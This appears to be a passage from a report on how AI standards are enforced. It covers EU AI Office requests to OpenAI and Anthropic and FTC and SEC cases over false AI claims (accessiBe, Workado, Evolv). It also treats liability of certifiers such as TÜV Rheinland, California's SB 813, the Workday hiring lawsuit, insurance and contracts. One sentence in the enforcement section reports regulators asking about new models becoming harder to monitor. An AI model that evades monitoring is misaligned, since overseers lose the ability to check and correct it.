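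The Code of Practice is more specific and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Signatories don't first have to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased, as developers do under California's definition of a critical incident. But the Code can't extend the Act to activities that the Act exempts.

### Enforcement so far

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to a range of developers. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their stricter duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. These channels should help it learn of problems that do not appear in any report.

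In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

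By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, its questions included how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An auditor would want the same information, but the Commission can fine a company that withholds it.

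On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after the powers began, the Commission had opened no formal case against either company, and no fine under the new rules had become public.

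Four months is a short time for a regulator. The case against X took almost two years from its formal opening to the fine. If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long, the decision would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would probably be long out of date. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk sooner, but only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern.

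Evaluations need specialists, and the AI Office has few. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. Virkkunen told a member of parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These staff have to cover every major developer of general-purpose models.

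*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The open letter asks the Commission to follow its questions with the rest of its powers where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Independent auditors could do some of the testing for the AI Office, since Article 92 lets the Commission appoint outside experts. The regulator would then choose the auditor, as the random draw did in Gujarat, and the developer could not replace an auditor whose findings it disliked.

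### High-risk systems and national authorities

Once the postponed rules apply, national authorities will oversee most high-risk systems, such as the X-ray software or a tool that sorts job applications, instead of the AI Office. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. If the provider doesn't act in time, the authority can ban or withdraw the system.

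An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose the X-ray software passes an official standard that checks only its average accuracy, and a hospital then discovers that it misses 11% of pneumonias in patients over 80. The authority could still order the company to deal with the danger. This power provides a remedy when the first of the five conditions fails, as long as someone notices the harm and reports it.

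The hospital also needs an authority to report it to. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for enforcing the Act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. The postponement gives the others until December 2027, when the first of the high-risk rules will apply.

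## When a company's claim to meet a standard is false

Suppose the X-ray company tells hospitals that its software misses fewer than 5% of pneumonias in every age group, though no law requires this. The software misses 11% in patients over 80, so the claim is false. In the United States, the company has probably broken the law by making it, because *deception law* forbids companies to mislead their customers. A company is free to ignore a voluntary standard, but if it falsely claims to meet one, regulators can enforce that standard against it even though no legislature adopted it.

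The FTC enforces the main federal law against deceptive claims. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company also needs reasonable evidence for a factual claim before making it. The X-ray company would break the law by advertising a 5% limit without testing older patients, even if later tests put the rate at 4%. The FTC used deception law against TRUSTe, the seller of privacy seals, over the yearly checks it had skipped.

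### accessiBe and the accessibility guidelines

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. US federal agencies must follow them, but no federal rule requires most private businesses to do so. accessiBe sold a plug-in, typically for $490 a year, and advertised that its AI would make any website comply with WCAG within 48 hours.

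According to the FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe, people who checked customers' websites by hand found basic failures. On some sites, the software that reads pages aloud to blind visitors described pictures of filet mignon and bison as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" or "gluten-free item" and announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. Some visitors who navigated by keyboard could enter a search box but not leave it. accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they examined.

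The wording of the standard helped the FTC because WCAG consists of specific criteria that a tester can check. A site that fails even one relevant criterion at the two basic levels does not comply, so a video without captions is enough to disprove the claim. The FTC said only that sites failed "in a number of instances", so its case does not show how much the plug-in helped disabled visitors overall. In its *FTC Settlement Statement*, accessiBe strongly disagreed with the allegations and blamed outdated information and flawed testing.

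accessiBe settled without admitting the allegations. It agreed to pay $1 million and to stop claiming that its automated products ensure compliance unless it has sound evidence. The FTC may use the money for refunds. accessiBe's home page had boasted of 167,743 customers. If that number was accurate and all of them shared the money equally, each would get about $6. When a company called Accessible Web asked for a larger payment, the FTC (2025) replied that the order "provides comprehensive relief overall".

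### Workado and the 98.3% detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado alleges that the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it for its customers' purposes. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it with their test results. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results for academic text, although it sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

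On non-academic text, the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The FTC's press release mistakenly gave 53% as the overall accuracy and compared the tool to a coin toss, which is fair only for AI-written text. Workado had no evidence for 98.3%, whichever figure is used. If half the test passages were human and both figures came from the same test, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human ones, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. Such a tool would seldom flag an honest student's essay, but it would miss nearly half of the AI-written ones.

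Workado paid nothing under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, but it had to email its subscribers, some of whom had paid $49 a month, about the settlement. The required email states that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim, but it does not give the measured accuracy. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to independent testing. The second group also wanted subscribers told that they could cancel. The FTC declined both requests because it thought the ban on unsupported claims gave enough protection.

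The order's rules on evidence are stricter than those of many audit standards. If Workado advertises an accuracy figure again, it must keep records of how it separated its test data from its training data and why the test data suited the tool's expected use. Workado could not have met the second requirement for its 98.3% figure.

### Evolv and the missed knife

Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of falsely advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

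A single missed knife disproves a promise to detect all weapons, but it is weak evidence that Evolv's scanners are worse than metal detectors, which also miss weapons. The false alarms are more informative, because Evolv promised that schools could catch weapons without stopping students over laptops and binders.

Evolv also settled without paying. The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars the company from making unsupported claims about its products, including claims about test results. The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. A school qualified if it had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but not if it had first run a trial of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more after using them for 45 days. The reason for these exclusions was probably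 that such schools were thought to know what they were buying. The exclusions left about 4% of Evolv's scanners open to cancellation, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

Evolv (2025) reported that only five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, reducing its annual revenue by about $445,000. Evolv took this as a sign of satisfaction, and four of the 65 did buy more scanners. But a school that cancelled got no refund for past payments and had to find another way to screen students. The notice it received described misleading marketing but left out any mention of knives the scanners had missed.

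| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Payment | What customers got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accessiBe | Any website meets WCAG within 48 hours | Failures in manual tests, including the company's own | $1 million | Possible refunds |
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy | 74.5% at best on non-academic text | None | An email |
| Evolv | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | A missed knife, then a 50% false alarm rate | None | For some schools, 60 days to cancel |

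### Why a first offence is cheap

The FTC has limited power to recover money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC cannot obtain refunds or a company's profits under Section 13(b), the provision that lets it ask a court for an injunction. The FTC brought the Evolv case under that provision.

*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the case against Evolv but argues that even giving schools the right to cancel went too far, because it released them from payments they owed under their contracts. Andrew Ferguson, another commissioner who later became chairman, disagreed. He thought the FTC could stop Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won through false claims.

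The FTC can still get money in other ways, but it usually has to prove more. One way is to show that a company knew the agency had already ruled a practice deceptive. In the accessiBe case, the FTC alleged this kind of knowledge about the company's payments for reviews that looked independent, including $1,900 for one on a web-design site, but not about its WCAG claims. The reviews may therefore be part of the reason accessiBe paid $1 million while the other two paid nothing.

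Once an order is final, the company can face civil penalties for each violation, according to the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with accessiBe. The Workado order lasts 20 years. A second false claim could therefore be expensive, but a company may keep most of what it earned from the first. If a detector like Workado's had a hypothetical 1,000 subscribers who each paid $49 a month for a year, it would bring in $588,000, and an order like Workado's would not require the company to repay any of it.

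### Claims to investors

Companies also exaggerate their AI to investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can fine them for a first offence. Its test is similar, in that a false statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

The SEC announced its first two settlements over false claims about AI, often called "AI washing", in March 2024. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said that it used machine learning to turn its clients' data into investment decisions, but it had not built the system. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

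In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through ordering. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people had to help with most orders. The SEC imposed no penalty, partly because Presto had cooperated and was short of money. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. They alleged that contract workers completed almost all of the purchases by hand.

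These cases were mostly about whether a company used AI at all, which is easier to prove than whether its AI is safe. None concerned a safety audit or a certificate, but the same law would apply if a listed company falsely told shareholders that its model had passed an independent test. Investors can also lose far more than a subscriber who paid $49 a month, which gives a regulator more reason to act.

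### Claims to government buyers

The law is much harsher on a company that lies to a government customer. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to check whether its claim is true. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

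A cybersecurity case shows what could happen to a company that misreports the result of an AI audit. MORSECORP, a US defence contractor, had to follow a federal security standard and report a compliance score on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's lawsuit, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

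The consultant found the problem and reported it to the client, as the auditors of New York's hiring tools apparently did. The New York findings stayed private, but here someone had a financial reason to go to court. The consultant's report also made it hard for MORSECORP to argue that it was simply mistaken after July 2022.

If the X-ray company sold its software to a federal veterans' hospital for $2 million and falsely certified that it met the 5% limit, it could owe up to $6 million plus penalties. The government would have to show that the limit mattered to its decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. If the hospital learned about the 11% and renewed the contract anyway, that would weaken the government's case.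 The contract also has to require something specific, because a whistleblower would have difficulty proving that a company falsely claimed to provide "trustworthy AI."

### The order the FTC set aside

Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2024 the FTC finalised an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews. The order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. On 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* describes this as the agency's first step under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Under the plan, the FTC was to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

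The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original case had never shown a violation. The agency had not alleged that anyone published a false review written with Rytr, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit.

Nobody accused Rytr of exaggerating what its tool could do, so the FTC's decision to drop the Rytr order is weak evidence that the government has stopped caring about false claims. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from the original order, but both were on the commission when it unanimously approved the accessiBe and Workado orders in 2025. When the FTC dropped the Rytr order, it also said it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do.

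Still, an order that was meant to last 20 years lasted about one. A company under an order can ask a friendlier commission to lift it, and new leaders can bring fewer cases without announcing any change. State attorneys general can partly make up for weaker enforcement by suing under their own laws, as California is trying to do in its suit against OpenAI. Unanimous orders will probably last longer than divided ones, since a later commission is less likely to include members who opposed them.

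### Vague claims and silence

Deception law is most useful against claims that someone can test. The FTC could compare "98.3%" with 74.5%, and "any website" with a website that failed. The law therefore makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, as do penalties for breaking a published framework. A lawyer might advise the X-ray company to replace its 5% promise with a slogan about "responsible AI", which would leave hospitals with less information.

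Vague wording does not always protect a company, because the FTC also considers what a claim implies. If the X-ray company put its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate beside the words "proven safe for every patient", a hospital could reasonably think that someone had tested the software on every kind of patient. A company can also mislead by leaving something out. The FTC alleged that accessiBe had buried the fact that its plug-in did not fix PDFs, videos or pages on other companies' websites. But a deception case is harder to make when a company says less, and a company that publishes no claims about accuracy faces little risk under deception law.

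Competition can push companies to disclose their error rates. If one company's software misses 2% of pneumonias in very old patients and a rival's misses 4%, the first company will want to advertise its figure. Once it does, the rival has a reason to publish too, since hospitals may assume that a silent company has something worse to hide. This works only if hospitals ask for the figures and can believe them. Penalties for false claims make the figures more believable, but many buyers never ask, and the companies with the worst results have the least reason to volunteer them.

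Laws can prohibit companies from staying silent. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a law made the X-ray company publish its miss rate for each age group, the company would have to reveal the 11%, lie about it or break the law by publishing nothing. If it lied, a regulator could punish it for deception even if the publication law had weak penalties. But the law would have to specify the age groups and the testing method, or the company could truthfully publish a reassuring average instead.

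## Lawsuits, insurance and contracts after a standard is not met

Suppose the X-ray software reports "no pneumonia" for an 84-year-old woman. The hospital sends her home, and she suffers permanent lung damage. The FTC can stop the company from advertising a false miss rate, but that won't pay for her care. She will probably have to sue for *negligence*, which means showing that the defendant owed her a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused her injury.

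### Standards as evidence of care

In a negligence case, a technical standard can help a court decide what a reasonable company would have done. If the company broke a safety law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, many US states treat that as negligence in itself or presume negligence. If it did not meet a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, a jury can weigh that failure only as evidence of negligence.

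Either way, the breach must be connected to the injury. An auditor would record a nonconformity if the company forgot its annual management review, but holding it might not have prevented the missed pneumonia. Skipping a test on patients over 80 would damage the company's defence much more.

Meeting a standard is evidence of care, but rarely a full defence. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after their crews missed the weather warnings because neither tug had a working radio. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A company that met every requirement of its standard while knowing about the 11% would face the same argument.

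Official approval sometimes gives manufacturers much stronger protection against lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that had passed the US Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most diagnostic AI goes through a less demanding review, which mainly compares a device with one already on sale and does not give this protection.

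### Whom the patient could sue

The woman's best claim is against the X-ray company. In discovery, she could obtain the test report showing the 11% figure and the document in which a manager accepted that risk. That document might have satisfied an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, but in court it would show that the company knew about the risk.

She could also argue that the software was a defective product, a claim that in many places does not require proof of carelessness. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software. Under the directive, if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. An official finding that the software broke such a requirement would therefore help a patient in Europe considerably.

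The hospital might be liable too. It had decided that no software should miss more than 5% of cases in any age group, so it would have to explain why it did not ask for the figures. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a poor answer, since it covers how the company manages AI rather than the software's accuracy. If the company had warned the hospital about using the software on older patients and the hospital ignored the warning, the hospital would bear more of the blame.

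The claim against the certifier is the hardest to win. The patient had no contract with it and had probably never heard of it. The certifier would reply that it had promised to sample a management system and had done so.

Courts have occasionally let people sue over a seal of approval even though they had no contract with the organization that issued it. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. She said she had relied on the seal when she bought them. A hospital patient would usually struggle to say the same about a certificate held by one of the hospital's suppliers, because patients rarely see those certificates.

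### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Thousands of women with breast implants have tested whether injured people can sue a certifier. From 2001 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. It visited PIP eight times in ten years and announced every visit. PIP collapsed after the fraud came to light in 2010, and many of the women sought compensation from TÜV instead.

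TÜV argued in its defence that it was required to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could make the same argument.

In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice partly agreed with TÜV in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, a case referred by the German courts. It held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggests that a device may break the rules, the notified body must take all necessary steps to find out. The court left the conditions under which a patient can claim damages to each country's law.

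Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because nothing had given TÜV reason to be suspicious. In 2020, the same court accepted in a case brought by a health insurer that the duties of notified bodies exist partly to protect patients. A claim in Germany is therefore possible in principle, but the claimant has to prove there was a warning sign.

French courts took longer and overturned earlier rulings more than once. A lower court found TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeals court cleared it in 2015, which meant hundreds of women might have to return the money. In October 2018 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, ordered a retrial (Hielard and Taix, 2018).

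TÜV had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the Cour de cassation reasoned that TÜV should therefore have investigated further, and might have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the implants it sold. To illustrate with invented numbers, a factory that buys three tonnes of gel can fill 10,000 implants at 300 grams each. If it sold 50,000, an auditor could tell from the records that something was wrong, without inspecting an implant.

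In February 2021, an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence relied on this discrepancy when it ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The case included more than 13,000 women, so the total is at least €39 million. Other appeals courts ruled very differently that year, and the Cour de cassation issued four more decisions on 25 May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

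In two 2024 rulings, French judges went beyond the EU court's minimum. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the judges held that the certifier, TÜV, could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have exposed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites both rulings. The rulings establish that TÜV can be liable but do not settle what compensation each woman will receive.

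French criminal courts had meanwhile recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. The two positions are compatible, because PIP deceived TÜV and a more careful certifier might still have caught the fraud.

For AI, the PIP cases matter most to the notified bodies that will assess high-risk systems under the AI Act. If the X-ray company's complaints file contained dozens of reports of missed pneumonia in older patients, a notified body that read the file and did nothing would be in a position much like TÜV's. A private ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has no comparable legal role, so a patient would find it harder to show that the certifier owed her a duty.

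The scandal also led to an EU law that requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years.

### California's abandoned shield

Legislators can also make certification protect a company from lawsuits. The first version of California's SB 813, which became one of the state's two laws on AI auditors in 2026, would have done this. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and the certificate would have been a defence in court. The table shows what would have happened to the patient's claim under each version of the bill if the X-ray software had been certified.

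| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence to claims for injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Evidence to the contrary, such as the 11% |
| January 2026 | No special protection | Ordinary negligence |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Ordinary negligence |

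Certification would have been voluntary, and supporters saw protection from lawsuits as a reward that would give developers a reason to seek it. The law firm Pillsbury argued that the bill would reduce uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation. A group of academics and civil-society experts added that independent certifiers could update their standards faster than a government agency.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) harshly criticized the first version. It gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could have recovered nothing from either the company or the developer, because the misconduct was reckless rather than intentional. A company using certified software would also have had a reason not to look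 for faults, since faults it did not know about could not be held against it.

The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The worst penalty for a bad certifier would have been losing its designation. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

Lawyers for injured consumers objected that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard, so a company with a meaningful certificate would get credit for it without a new law. They argued that the shield would make a difference mainly when the certificate was not good enough to persuade a court.

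That objection is convincing against the first version. The second, a presumption of care that contrary evidence could defeat, would have changed much less, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It might still have discouraged some people from suing or influenced a jury. The woman with lung damage could have overcome it with the company's own test report, if her case got far enough for her lawyers to see it.

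The bill stalled in a Senate committee on 23 May 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025). Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, revived it in January 2026 with a state commission in place of the legal protection, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. Parts of the technology industry had opposed the bill even with the legal protection, because they found the criteria unclear. After the protection was removed, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives" (California Senate Rules Committee, *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026). The complaint was fair, because a developer now gets little from a voluntary audit except evidence it might one day use in court.

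### Mobley v. Workday

Workday's certificates have not stopped a major US lawsuit over its hiring software. Derek Mobley, who says that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions, sued Workday in 2023. He and the other plaintiffs allege discrimination against applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. Rejected applicants would normally sue the employer, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

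In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Workday had objected that its tools affect applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court found that the applicants shared an injury, being denied the chance to compete on equal terms.

Less than four weeks later, Workday (2025) announced that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an outside attestation that it follows the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk. The company said this "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces risks to fundamental rights. But the lawsuit is about whether particular features unfairly screened out older, Black, female or disabled applicants, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not have to measure that.

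Two rulings in 2026 mostly went against Workday. In March, Lin held that job applicants can sue over practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally, according to HR Dive (2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Such tests could help Workday at trial, but they did not get the claims dismissed.

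On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It points out that applicants reported the same result, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rejection rate for each age group with and without the feature. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert could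 not analyse age because the data obtained in discovery did not include it. New York City's compulsory bias audits would not have supplied this data, because they leave out age too.

Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. If courts accept this argument, a rejected applicant may have to sue hundreds of employers that know little about the software they rent. If courts reject it, Workday could owe large damages. Workday says the proposed classes could include millions of applicants. A hypothetical $500 each for two million people would be $1 billion, more than 1,800 times the most New York City could fine an employer for one violation lasting a year.

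Private lawsuits also matter more now that the federal government has withdrawn from this field. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop enforcing claims based on unequal effects rather than intent, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

### Insurance

An insurer can ask for precautions before anyone is injured, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward. Suppose the X-ray company has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 million claim. An insurer would have to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover that risk. If testing every age group and warning hospitals halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $50,000, and the company would gain if the precautions cost $30,000. But the insurer must first know how much the precautions reduce the risk, and there have been too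 few AI claims to calculate this with any confidence.

Some insurers have responded to this uncertainty by excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for some professional and management policies. The X-ray software classifies images and does not generate anything, so harm it causes might fall outside the first exclusion but not the second. The existence of these clauses does not show how many policies contain them.

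Other insurers sell cover that depends on an assessment. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses the model, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected and the customer is sued. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines its own standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

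An insurer that checks a system has a better incentive to be careful than the sellers of privacy seals had, because it loses money if it approves a bad system. The incentive is weaker if the company doing the checking passes the risk to somebody else and keeps a commission.

These companies predict that insurance will push AI developers to become safer, much as it encouraged factories to install sprinklers. That is plausible, but their products are new, and the public evidence is mostly announcements rather than data showing fewer accidents. Pillsbury advises companies to consider certification when they arrange insurance, but that advice isn't evidence of fewer accidents either.

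Older fields offer some evidence. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on malpractice claims to learn how patients had been injured, and adopted standards for monitoring breathing and oxygen. Deaths and premiums later fell, although better equipment arrived at the same time. Insurers contributed mainly their records of what had gone wrong, and AI insurers do not yet have many such records.

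A company can lose its insurance cover by misreporting its safeguards. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it required *multi-factor authentication*, a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers found that the company used it only for its firewall, and sued to cancel the policy. The two sides agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed. The X-ray company could lose its cover in the same way if it told its insurer that it tested every age group and did not. This could also harm the patient, because an uninsured company may be unable to pay her.

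Women who got PIP implants outside France had a similar problem, because PIP's insurance covered only operations in France. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice refused to treat that limit as unlawful discrimination under EU law, so a German patient could not rely on the policy. This was another reason the claims against TÜV mattered.

### Contracts

A large buyer can write its own standard and enforce it without a regulator. The hospital's contract could require a miss rate below 5% in every age group, let the hospital test the software every three months, and give the company 30 days to fix a failure. If the company did not fix it in time, the hospital could stop paying and end the contract. This would fix several faults of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the buyer would choose the measure, see the result and be able to act on it.

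Governments have begun to publish such terms. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI include a right to audit the supplier. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 says federal contracts for large language models must require compliance with principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these principles and failed to correct the problem, the supplier must pay to have the system removed. But a supplier could not easily predict whether it would pass, because "ideological neutrality" is much harder to test than a miss rate.

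A right to cancel is useful only if the buyer can realistically use it. Few of Evolv's customers cancelled when the FTC gave them the chance. The hospital might also find it hard to cancel if it had trained its staff on the X-ray software, connected it to its patient records, and needed a year to replace it. It could reduce this problem by testing two products before it signed, or by agreeing a price cut for each month the software missed the standard.

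Small buyers usually have to accept the supplier's terms. A clinic with two doctors cannot demand an audit from a large software company, and it may have too few patients over 80 to measure the miss rate on its own. If the software misses 11% of pneumonia cases in that group and the clinic sees ten such cases in a year, there is about a 31% chance that the software will miss none of them. The clinic could pool test results with others, or insist on the terms a large hospital has already won.

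Customers' threats to leave probably influence suppliers, as Delve's loss of clients suggests. But those clients left after public allegations, and nobody has shown that an audit clause made an AI product safer. Contracts are usually confidential, so researchers cannot easily count how often buyers use audit clauses or compare suppliers that accept them with those that refuse.
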